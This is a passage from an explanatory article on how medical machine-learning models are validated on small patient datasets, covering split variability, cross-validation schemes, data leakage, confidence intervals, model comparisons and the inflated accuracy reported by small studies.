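Using 25 times as many patients cut the range by more than four-fifths for one fixed version, but by only about 15% across all versions. The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, so it did not reveal this variation. A bootstrap that repeats a single version would miss most of it.

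Retuning is only one cause of the larger ranges. Some of the variation comes from real differences between the hospitals' patients, and some comes from bad models. With 400 training patients, the AUC of individual models ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, and using some of them to guide surgery would have done more harm than good. A careful developer would discard those models, which would narrow the range. However, the 594 versions all used the same six predictors and included no neural networks or support vector machines, so they cover only some of the choices a real developer has.

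## Dividing patients into training and test groups

A hospital with 300 patient records must use them both to train a model and to test it. A model learns better from more patients, and its test score is more reliable when the test set is larger, but patients in the test set cannot be used for training. The developer can retrain on all 300 after the test, but the score was measured on the earlier model, not the one doctors would use. The split is usually random, so it is one more arbitrary choice that can change a patient's result.

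Single splits are still common. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, examined 152 models from 62 cancer papers published in 2019. A split was the most common way of checking the models, used in 45% of the papers. Only 34% of the models properly accounted for overfitting.

### Holding back 300 of 752 patients

Riley and Collins measured how holding patients back from training affected a random forest with trees limited to three levels. When trained on all 752 heart attack patients, the forest had a mean absolute prediction error of 0.019. They then trained it on 452 randomly chosen patients and used the other 300 to recalibrate it, which means fitting a small regression that corrects the forest's predicted risks, much like Platt scaling. They made a new random split in every bootstrap sample to capture the effect of the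 split. The error rose to 0.045, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.82.

They attribute the increase mainly to the smaller training sample, but this may understate the other causes. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, as it roughly did in the British primary-care data, training on 452 patients instead of 752 would raise it only to about 0.025. The rest of the increase would come from the random split and from a correction based on about 21 deaths. The experiment did not separate these effects, and it did not include a neural network or a support vector machine. The 300 patients removed from training were used for recalibration rather than testing, but the forest has fewer patients to train on in either case.

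### The same patients, split a thousand times

An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, tested how much a model's score depends on the split. Radiomics means computing many numerical features from a medical scan. One dataset had brain scans from 167 patients with either a glioblastoma or a metastasis, and the other had scans from 258 patients with either a low-grade or a high-grade meningioma. The researchers split each dataset 1,000 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, keeping the proportions of the two diagnoses the same. For each split, they tuned a lasso model by five-fold cross-validation on the training set and then tested it. They repeated the experiment with half the patients.

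| Task | Patients | Mean test AUC | Standard deviation across splits | Average gap between cross-validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis | 167 | 0.928 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Glioblastoma or metastasis, half the data | about 84 | 0.879 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
| Meningioma grade | 258 | 0.799 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Meningioma grade, half the data | 129 | 0.697 | 0.073 | 0.092 |

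In one split of the 258 meningioma patients, the AUC was 0.882 in cross-validation and 0.667 on the test set. In another, it was 0.709 in cross-validation and 0.911 on the test set. Depending on the split, a paper using the same patients and method would therefore report either a model that performed poorly on the test set or an excellent one.

Training and test scores tend to move in opposite directions because the pool of patients is fixed, so easy cases that land in the training set are missing from the test set. *Classification performance bias between training and test sets* also found that, in mammograms of 700 patients with very early breast cancer, splits with a higher training score had a lower test score. Balancing the two sets by age, lesion size and the share of patients with invasive cancer reduced the discrepancies only slightly.

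In *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors*, which covered ten imaging datasets, the split between training and test groups explained 9% of the variation in performance, less than the choice of dataset did. But a hospital has only one dataset, so the split would explain a larger share of the variation in its results.

### Reporting the best split

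Results vary with the split, so a developer who tries several splits and reports only the best result overstates the model's performance. In one comparison of six methods, researchers trained and tested each method 50 times, with a new split of the data each time. The table gives the number of misclassified test records, with standard deviations calculated from the published standard errors.

| Method | Errors in the best split | Average errors | Standard deviation |
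|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming (a search that evolves formulas) | 10 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Multilayer perceptron (an ordinary neural network) | 10 | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| Random forest | 12 | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| Support vector machine, linear kernel | 13 | 18.3 | 2.6 |
| Support vector machine, quadratic kernel | 14 | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Support vector machine, cubic kernel | 15 | 17.6 | 1.2 |

The neural network ties for first place on its best split but ranks fifth on average. The two support vector machines with curved kernels make the most errors on their best splits, even though one of them has the second-lowest average error, because their results varied least. Picking the best of 50 splits therefore favors unstable methods. A hospital that adopted the neural network because it made only ten errors on its best split should expect about 18 on a similar set of records.

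Picking the best random seed has a similar effect. Across the benchmark datasets in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, it raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.045. The "upto 97%" from the Sahara hospital may also be the best result from several seeds.

### Testing every patient once

Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing. With 250 patients and five folds, the program trains five models on 200 patients each and tests each model on the other 50. Every patient then has one prediction from a model trained without that patient's data. The developer computes one score from all 250 predictions or averages the scores of the five models.

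The cross-validated score is slightly too low on average, because each model is trained on fewer patients than the final one. If the AUC followed the learning curve $0.85 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, a model trained on all 250 patients would have an AUC of 0.787. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 225 patients, would give 0.783 on average, five-fold 0.779, and a single 70/30 split 0.774. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07 that An and colleagues found between splits, so the main drawback of a single split is its variance. Cross-validation tests on 250 patients instead of 75, which cuts the chance error in the score by roughly 45%.

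Stratified splitting keeps the share of patients with the outcome about the same in every fold. It matters most when the outcome is rare. If 21 of 300 patients died and the program assigns patients to ten folds at random, each fold has about a 10% chance of containing no deaths, in which case its AUC can't be calculated. With stratification, every fold has two or three deaths. Stratifying by diagnosis doesn't balance other features, which is why An and colleagues' splits still varied so much.

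Repeated cross-validation reshuffles the patients and runs the whole procedure again, perhaps ten times, then averages the results. Averaging removes most of the variation caused by how the patients were divided, but it can't remove the variation caused by which patients were sampled, since every repeat uses the same 250 people.

### Tuning and testing on the same patients

Cross-validation gives a fair score for settings chosen in advance, but if the developer also uses it to choose the settings, the winning score is too high. Suppose 20 combinations of settings all have a true AUC of 0.66, and their cross-validation scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 will score about 0.75 on average. In practice, all the combinations are tested on the same patients, so their errors are partly correlated and the overestimate is smaller for a given number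 of combinations. However, developers often try hundreds of combinations, which increases it.

Nested cross-validation keeps the two tasks apart. With 250 patients, it works as follows:

1. The program divides the patients into five outer folds and sets one aside, which leaves 200.
2. It runs a complete ten-fold cross-validation on the 200 patients to choose the settings.
3. It trains a model with those settings on the 200 and tests it on the 50 it set aside.
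4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 for the other four outer folds and averages the five scores.
5. It runs one ordinary cross-validation on all 250 patients to choose the settings for the final model, then trains that model on everyone.

The chosen settings may differ across the five outer folds, so the score measures the whole development procedure, not one fixed model. With Hsu and colleagues' grid of 110 combinations, steps 1 to 4 require training about 5,500 support vector machines.

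Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, compared these schemes on 32 imaging datasets, most with 100 to 300 patients. He set aside half of each dataset, applied each scheme to the other half, and compared its estimate with the final model's AUC on the held-out half. He did this ten times per dataset. The models included support vector machines, and the grid covered three ways of selecting features, up to 32 features and several settings.

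| Scheme | Estimated AUC | AUC on the other half | Overestimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.092 (0.062) |
| Five-fold, repeated five times | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.062 (0.055) |
| Five-fold on 70% of the patients, tested on 30% | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.002 (0.057) |
| Nested, five outer and ten inner folds | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.000 (0.032) |

Holding out 30% of the patients gives an almost unbiased estimate of performance, but the estimate is nearly twice as variable as with nested cross-validation. Repeating ordinary cross-validation removes about a third of the bias, probably because averaging reduces the noise that the search can overfit. Using ten folds without repeats raised the overestimate to 0.102.

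The result doesn't apply to every hospital dataset. Demircioğlu ran the same comparison on 110 datasets from the UCI repository that had few features relative to their size, and ordinary cross-validation overestimated the AUC by only 0.008. The average AUC there was 0.89, against about 0.66 for the scans, so good settings were easier to distinguish from noise. A dataset like Cleveland's, with 13 informative features, probably behaves more like the UCI datasets. One like Sahara's, which has 160 inputs for 250 patients, could behave more like the scans.

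### Correcting for optimism with the bootstrap

The bootstrap can estimate how much a model's score on its own training patients exaggerates. The developer then subtracts that amount, called the optimism:

1. Train the model on all patients and measure its AUC on the same patients.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and repeat the whole development process on it, including any tuning.
3. Measure the new model's AUC on its bootstrap sample and on the original patients. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
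4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times and average the differences.
5. Subtract the average from the AUC in step 1.

For example, if the original model has an AUC of 0.86 on its training patients, and the bootstrap models average 0.88 on their own samples and 0.81 on the original patients, the optimism is 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07 and the corrected AUC is 0.86 − 0.07 = 0.79. The final model is trained on every patient, and the estimate doesn't depend on a single division into training and test groups. But this method underestimates the optimism of a model that memorises patients, because each bootstrap sample contains most of the original patients.

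An and colleagues tested each bootstrap model only on the patients left out of its sample. They compared this method with cross-validation schemes on 20 meningioma splits in which the cross-validation score had been higher than the test-set score. In ten splits with a moderate gap, the median overestimate was 0.066 for cross-validation, 0.051 for cross-validation repeated ten times, 0.045 for nested cross-validation and 0.005 for the bootstrap. In the ten splits with the largest gaps, the medians were 0.184, 0.187, 0.166 and 0.134, in the same order.

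This comparison favors the bootstrap. Its models learn from fewer distinct patients than the final model does, so its estimates tend to be too low, and An and colleagues had picked splits in which the usual estimate was too high. The extreme splits are still informative, because no method corrected the estimates for them. If the test patients happen to be unlike the training patients, nothing computed from the training patients can show it.

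### Splits by patient, by hospital and by date

A random split of rows assumes that the rows are independent. In hospital records, a row may be a visit, a scan or a blood sample, and one person may have many rows, which are not independent of each other. Keeping all of a person's rows in the same group avoids this problem.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* uses an imaginary example to show why all of a person's recordings should be in the same group. A program tries to recognise Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten recordings. When the program is tested on a person left out of training, it gets about half of the people wrong, because the slow healthy person walks like a patient and the fast patient walks like a healthy person. When only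 one recording is left out at a time, accuracy is 100%, because the program has been trained on the same person's other nine recordings and can recognise the person instead of the disease. Splitting by person removes this bias, but the score becomes more variable, because ten recordings of one person now count as little more than one.

Splitting by hospital makes a harder test, because hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and practices. In the schizophrenia trials that Chekroud and colleagues studied, balanced accuracy fell from 0.60 in cross-validation within a trial to 0.54 on a different trial. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, split brain scans by site, using 871 people, 403 of them with autism, from 17 sites. They trained on 16 sites and tested on the remaining one,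 repeating this until every site had been the test set. They used nested tuning within the training sites, so the test site did not influence any modelling choice. The whole protocol took about an hour on one graphics processor.

One program initially reported a balanced accuracy of 0.999. It combined the scans with two questionnaire datasets in which the sum of the ten answers determined the diagnosis, so the features contained the label. Removing the questionnaires lowered the accuracy by 0.362. Replacing made-up outputs with real ones and no longer using the test site to choose the model lowered it by another 0.080. Combining the models without using the test site, and reporting the best remaining system, raised it by 0.089. Correcting for differences between scanners without using the test site's data lowered it by 0.013, to 0.632. A support vector machine with a radial kernel had an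 AUC of 0.679, compared with 0.648 for the more elaborate neural network, and did better than the network at 13 of the 17 sites. The network did worse than chance at two sites, which shows how much a score from a single outside hospital can vary.

A split by date trains the model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones. This matches how a hospital would use the model, on patients who arrive after training, as tests, treatments and ways of coding change over the years. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends splitting by date to prevent leakage. With only a few hundred patients, this has serious drawbacks. The data have only one chronological order, so the developer can't average results over reshuffled splits, and the model isn't trained on the most recent patients, who are the most like future ones.

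### Leakage at each step before the split

Data leakage occurs when information from the test patients reaches the model before the test. It can happen at any preparation step that the developer applies to the whole dataset, and the amount of leakage depends mostly on whether the step uses the labels.

A developer who scales features using averages and standard deviations from all patients lets the test set slightly influence the training data. *The effect of feature normalization methods in radiomics* compared scaling before cross-validation with scaling inside it. The average difference in AUC was about 0.001 for most scaling methods. The largest was 0.022, for a rarely used method based on the hyperbolic tangent. Scaling uses no labels, so it can't pass on a test patient's diagnosis, but *bioLeak* (2026) cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that steps without labels can also bias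 cross-validation.

Filling in missing values before the split also lets test patients' data affect the training data. *Construction and validation of a machine learning model for predicting anastomotic leak*, published in July 2026, filled in the missing values in all its records before a 70:30 split and acknowledges the problem. It also used the outcome to estimate those values, so a test patient's estimated blood result could depend on whether that patient had the complication. This is a more serious form of data leakage than using averages. Fewer than 5% of the values were missing, which limits the effect.

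Sources disagree about how to fill in missing values. *Ten key considerations* advises doing so separately in the training and test sets. The anastomotic leak study recommends developing the procedure on the training set and then applying it to the test set. The second method is closer to real use, because a doctor with one new patient has no test set from which to estimate the missing values.

Choosing the most predictive features using all patients' labels is among the most damaging leaks. With thousands of features, many will match the labels by chance, and selecting them using every patient means those matches also hold in the test patients. In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection*, Demircioğlu (2021) compared selecting features before ten-fold cross-validation with selecting them inside each fold. The study used ten imaging datasets and seven methods, including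 neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives the best AUC for five of the datasets.

| Data | Patients | Features | Selection inside the folds | Selection on all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | 100 | 7,105 | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| Lung CT, third hospital | 183 | 1,004 | 0.621 | 0.770 |
| Lung CT, first hospital | 293 | 1,004 | 0.636 | 0.765 |
| Prostate MRI, another hospital | 260 | 264 | 0.965 | 0.985 |
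| Lung PET | 262 | 117 | 0.646 | 0.687 |

The bias grew with the number of features per patient. In the last row, the difference could be due to chance.

Selecting features on everyone, including the test group, exaggerates performance more when the features are only weakly related to the outcome. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted characteristics of young people from brain scans and measured the correlation between predicted and true values. Selecting features on everyone raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.83 for age, and from 0.01 to 0.48 for attention problems, which the scans could not otherwise predict.

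When few patients have a condition, developers sometimes oversample them by adding copies or creating artificial patients. The popular SMOTE method places an artificial patient between two similar real ones. If developers oversample before the split, the training set contains near-copies of test patients, with their labels. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, found that this mistake raised the AUC by up to 0.34 on 15 datasets. On simulated patients with random outcomes, for whom an unbiased AUC is about 0.5, it produced AUCs up to 0.90. The bias grew by roughly 0.10 each time the ratio of healthy to sick patients rose by one. From this, he estimates that a published AUC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists can't see may really be 0.65 to 0.70.

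Undersampling discards patients from the larger group, so it creates no copies, and its bias was at most 0.042. *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* also found no bias with undersampling. SMOTE inflated the AUC by as much as 0.23 on a small lung dataset, but very little on very large datasets.

The same patient can end up in both the training and test groups because hospital tables can contain accidental duplicates as well as repeat visits. Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated 20% of the people in their data, which raised the correlation by 0.28 for attention problems, 0.14 for a reasoning test and 0.04 for age. The effect was smaller in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, where 10% duplicates raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.026 in flexible models. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), duplicates did the most harm to random forests, which memorise well, while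 leaked feature selection did more harm to logistic regression. Repeated images can inflate results far more. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* cites a study in which splitting brain scans by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 30–50%.

Some leaks have little effect on the score or even lower it. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' main experiments, putting members of one family in both the training and test groups changed the correlation by at most 0.02, and by up to 0.04 in a dataset made up only of twins. Correcting for scanner differences on all the data changed almost nothing, while removing the influence of background variables on all the data reduced the correlation by 0.02 to 0.09. In small samples, a single run isn't enough to tell how a leak affects the score. The apparent effect of family overlap ranged from −0.34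 to +0.25 across runs with 100 people, and from −0.12 to +0.13 with 400.

### How common leakage is

Leakage is still common in recent medical papers. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review from March 2026, found that 25 of 40 studies had selected features or filled in missing values using the whole dataset before splitting it. Of the 32 studies that scaled their data, 25 did not state that they had calculated the scaling from the training set alone. Of the 15 studies that followed patients over time, 12 split their data randomly instead of by date. Oversampling before the split seems to be rarer. Demircioğlu found strong signs of it in five of 34 radiomics papers from 2023.

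These counts depend on what papers disclose. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (October 2026), which covers appendicitis in children, reports that leakage from scaling and feature selection is common but often can't be detected from the published description, and that papers rarely explain whether they kept all of one child's records in the same group. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (October 2026) reports that many models "predict" kidney disease from the same laboratory values that doctors use to define it, a form of leakage that no split can prevent.

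Even careful researchers sometimes use test patients' data when building a model. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* (2025) re-examined a published model based on gene activity in mothers' blood and concluded that its developers had probably chosen the genes using the whole dataset. An earlier draft of the 2025 paper contained the same error, which went unnoticed until a reviewer pointed it out.

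## How much a small test group can show

Even a test group that never influenced the model is only a sample of the patients the model might be used on. A model that is right for 119 of 125 test patients scores 95.2%, but another 125 patients would probably give a somewhat different score. The model is either right or wrong about each patient, so the size of this sampling error is easy to calculate.

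### A confidence interval for a count

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method whose ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time. The simplest method for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ patients uses $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, but it is unreliable for small groups. If a model finds all five sick patients in a test group, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though five patients are too few to show that the model would find every sick patient.

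The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For 119 of 125, $\hat p$ is 0.952, the middle of the range is 0.939 and the distance to either end is 0.039. The true accuracy is therefore plausibly anywhere from about 90% to 98%. The middle is a little below the observed score because the formula pulls estimates towards 50%, and it pulls harder when $n$ is small.

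André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on 19 image classifiers and 12 diagnostic tasks. They drew 10,000 artificial test groups for each combination and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 10 cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained it close to 95% of the time, and an ordinary bootstrap interval 91% of the time. Above 25 cases, the choice of method hardly mattered. The typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide at 10 cases, and narrowing it to 10 points took about 250 cases.

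The formula assumes that the $n$ answers are independent, but the answers about the 52 medicines of one Sahara patient are not. Counting the 125 Sahara test patients as 6,500 separate answers would give a score of 95% a range of 94.4% to 95.5%, which is far too narrow.

### Only the sick patients count towards sensitivity

Suppose 25 of the 125 test patients have the disease and the model finds 20 of them. Its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 61% to 91% because only those 25 patients count toward sensitivity. The other 100 determine the specificity. If the model correctly identifies 80 of them as disease-free, its specificity is also 80%, with an interval from 71% to 87%.

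| Sick patients found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| 20 of 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |

Adding 1,000 healthy patients to the test group would leave every row unchanged.

The interval for 5 of 5 comes from the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. Its lower limit is the sensitivity $L$ at which a model would get five hits out of five 2.5% of the time, so $L^5 = 0.025$ and $L$ is 48%. The Wilson formula gives a lower limit of 57%. The exact method is deliberately cautious and tends to give wider intervals than necessary. With either method, five successes can't distinguish an excellent model from one that misses a third of the sick patients. In a test group of 125, about five patients would be taking a medicine that 4% of patients take.

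*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates how many cases are needed to measure the performance of programs that classify text with a given precision. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points either way, at 90% confidence, a researcher needs 99 positive cases. For a sensitivity of 80%, the researcher needs 170. If one patient in five is sick, the test groups would need about 500 and 850 patients.

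### AUC and calibration

With 25 sick and 100 healthy patients, the AUC rests on 2,500 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily, so it is much less certain than 2,500 separate comparisons would make it. A common approximation, by Hanley and McNeil, is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}$$

where $A$ is the AUC, $n_1$ the number of sick patients and $n_0$ the number of healthy ones. For an AUC of 0.80 with 25 sick and 100 healthy patients, the standard error is 0.056, and the 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.91. Raising the number of healthy patients from 100 to 1,000 shrinks the distance to either end only from 0.110 to 0.105. With 100 sick and 100 healthy patients it is 0.06.

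*Development and internal validation of a monocyte-to-albumin ratio-based risk assessment model* (August 2026) describes a model that predicts artery damage in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects young children. On 97 test patients, its AUC was 0.718, with an interval of 0.584 to 0.852, so the model may be barely better than guessing or quite good. Its sensitivity of 0.421 corresponds to 8 of 19 affected patients, with a Wilson interval of 23% to 64%.

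Calibration is even harder to check, because the predicted risks must be accurate at every level, and a small test group has only a few patients at each level. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 test groups of 100 patients each for a Covid-19 model assumed to be perfectly calibrated. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the test groups. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%.

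A protocol from December 2025, *The Pre-ECPR score for predicting favorable neurological outcomes after extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, states that 92 patients with 20 events will give only a rough estimate of the calibration slope. The expected 95% interval extends 0.7 either side of the estimate, so a model with a perfect slope of 1 could get an interval of 0.3 to 1.7. The expected interval for the AUC extends 0.12 either side.

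### Comparing two classifiers on the same patients

When two models are tested on the same 125 patients, both are right or both are wrong about most of them, and those patients don't help show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the patients on whom exactly one model is right.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 95 | 14 |
| Model A wrong | 6 | 10 |

Model A is right for 109 patients (87%) and model B for 101 (81%). They differ on 20 patients, with A right for 14 and B for 6. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right for any of these 20, and a split at least as uneven as 14–6 would occur 11.5% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, that is not enough to prefer A. A 15–5 split would be enough, because a split at least that uneven would occur 4.1% of the time.

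How large a difference 125 patients can detect therefore depends on how often the models differ.

| Patients on whom exactly one model is right | Least uneven significant split | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | none | – |
| 6 | 6–0 | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 15–5 | 8.0 points |
| 40 | 27–13 | 11.2 points |

These are the smallest observed differences that pass the test. The true difference must be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of passing with about 20 such patients. Most published comparisons involve much smaller differences.

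Comparing two models' separate confidence intervals is a poor substitute for McNemar's test, because the intervals ignore the fact that both models were tested on the same easy and difficult patients. Suppose A is right on 110 of 125 patients and B on 100, with 15 patients only A gets right and 5 only B gets right. Their intervals (81–93% and 72–86%) overlap, although McNemar's test finds a difference.

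Few researchers test whether one model's lead over another is statistically significant. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. Over 80% presented their own method as the best, but only 13% of the papers on classification used a significance test. The median lead in accuracy was one percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images. For 43 papers with enough detail, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the runner-up was in fact at least as good as the winner. It was above 5% in 86% of these papers and above 30% in 58%. This measure is more lenient than McNemar's test, as it gives about 4% for the 14–6 split above. The papers did not report how often both models were right, so the researchers assumed a typical value from other data, but their conclusion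 held when they varied it. Demonstrating a one-point lead would take at least 4,000 images.

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer trains ten models that all have a true accuracy of 80% and reports the one that does best on the test group. With 125 patients, a single model's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/125}$, or 3.6 percentage points. If the ten scores are independent, the highest will be about 85% on average, one and a half standard deviations above the true accuracy.

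| Test patients | Average score of one model | Average score of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 91% |
| 125 | 80% | 85% |
| 500 | 80% | 83% |

As with tuning in cross-validation, the gain is smaller when the candidates make some of the same mistakes. If the ten scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best score on 125 patients averages about 84%.

The cleanest solution is to choose one model before using the test set. A developer who wants to compare several models on the test set can instead widen the confidence interval for the best one. If that model is right for 107 of 125 patients, the ordinary 95% interval is 78% to 91%. If it was the best of ten, a standard correction divides the 5% error rate by ten, which widens the interval to 75% to 92%. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022) proposes a less crude correction. The method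 draws bootstrap samples of the test patients, scores every candidate on each sample, and uses the best result in each to estimate how much luck could have raised the winner's score. In the paper's simulations, testing several promising models this way led to better final models than testing only one, especially when there were few patients.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, looked at eight imaging contests that scored every entry on two separate test sets. In five of them, the typical change in an entry's score from one set to the other was larger than the gap between the winner and the entry at the top 10% mark.

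### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Published studies with fewer participants have tended to report higher accuracy, even though training on more patients should improve a model. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Half had 80 participants or fewer. The correlation between the logarithm of the sample size and the reported accuracy was −0.70. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* found correlations of −0.41 for brain-scan studies of established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first episodes of psychosis, the latter after dropping one outlier. Varoquaux and Cheplygina saw the same tendency in 478 studies of Alzheimer's disease.

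Chance in small test groups explains a good part of the instability. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, trained a linear support vector machine to recognise depression from brain scans, with an accuracy of about 61%. They then tested it, without retraining, on 1,000 random groups of each size. Its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% on groups of 20 and from 51% to 79% on groups of 100. It reached 70% or more in 30% of the groups of 20 and 13% of the groups of 100. If its true accuracy were 61%, chance alone would produce such scores in 28% of the groups of 20 and only 4% of the groups of 100, so the pool of 300 people from which they drew the groups was probably a little easier to classify than average. When they varied the training set instead and always tested on 300 people, they found no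 systematic overestimate.

Chance raises some scores and lowers others, so by itself it would spread out the results of small studies without raising their average. For the average to rise, low scores have to be left out. If journals published only accuracies of 70% or higher, a model with a true accuracy of 61% would reach that cutoff in 28% of studies with 20 test patients, and those studies would report an average accuracy of 74%. With 1,000 test patients, the model would almost never reach the cutoff.

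Researchers can also filter results themselves by trying many versions of a model and keeping the best. *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines* cites a contest on diagnosing dementia in which all 29 entrants overestimated their accuracy, by almost 20 points on average. Faulty validation adds to the overestimation. Vabalas and colleagues trained a support vector machine on pure noise, choosing features and settings on all the data before cross-validation, and it scored above chance even with 1,000 participants.

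Reviews from 2026 are more mixed. *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, from August, still shows smaller studies reporting higher AUCs. The four models with an AUC above 0.90 came from single hospitals with 82, 131, 325 and 539 patients, while studies of 6,236 and 30,926 patients reported 0.68 and 0.71. The review attributes the gap to overfitting.

Liu, Varathan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction models for deep vein thrombosis in hospitalized patients*, list 17 models for this one condition, and the results of the small studies are scattered rather than uniformly high.

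| Patients | Total | With thrombosis | AUC in training | AUC in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-back disease | 568 | 39 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Surgery for gynaecological cancer | 673 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Stomach cancer surgery | 693 | 38 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Pelvic fracture | 809 | 216 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| All hospital admissions | 3,078 | 353 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Heat treatment of leg veins | 21,549 | 345 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

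Two of the small studies report a validation AUC at least 0.10 above the training AUC. A model rarely does so much better on new patients than on those it was trained on, so the high validation AUCs are probably due to chance. In the largest study, the AUC fell from 1.00 in training to 0.71 in validation because its flexible model memorised the training patients.

Other reviews found no consistent link between sample size and performance, or found better results in larger studies. *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture* (May) examined 59 results for predicting fractures that fail to heal and found no consistent effect of sample size after adjusting for how each study tested its model. In *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* (January), the pooled AUC was 0.97 in studies with at least 200 patients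 and 0.91 in smaller ones. It was also lower in studies with a low risk of bias (0.86) than in the rest (0.95). *Application Value of Radiomics-Based Machine Learning for Preoperative Risk Stratification* (June), on bladder cancer, found significant small-study effects, but the number of patients was related to the AUC in only one of the groups it analysed.

*Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (May) infers publication bias from a lopsided plot of training AUCs. But such a plot can be lopsided even when no studies are missing, because an AUC near 1 automatically has a small standard error.

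Small studies may also have had easier tasks. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) makes this point about clinical prediction in general, where a study of 227,087 heart surgery patients reached an AUC of only 0.83 and several small studies report much higher values. Telling clear cases from healthy volunteers at a single hospital is easier than classifying patients in a registry that includes everyone. A high score from a small study is therefore a reason to check how it chose its patients and its final model, but not proof of a mistake.

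### How many events an evaluation needs

The traditional rule is to test a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. It comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which resampled a large dataset to test six published models. The 2024 guidance by Riley and colleagues uses such rules only as a starting point and calculates the number needed for each model. In their Covid-19 example, the expected AUC is 0.77 and 43% of patients have the outcome.

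| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

The largest number sets the size of the study. Narrowing the slope's interval to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients.

As an outcome gets rarer, the total number of patients needed to test a model rises much faster than the number needed who have the outcome. *P-POSSUM Falls Short* (October 2025), a paper on predicting complications of ovarian cancer surgery, calculates that testing a new model with an AUC of 0.7 takes 416 patients if half have the outcome, 1,538 if a fifth do and 18,839 if 2% do. Those totals include about 208, 308 and 377 patients with the outcome.

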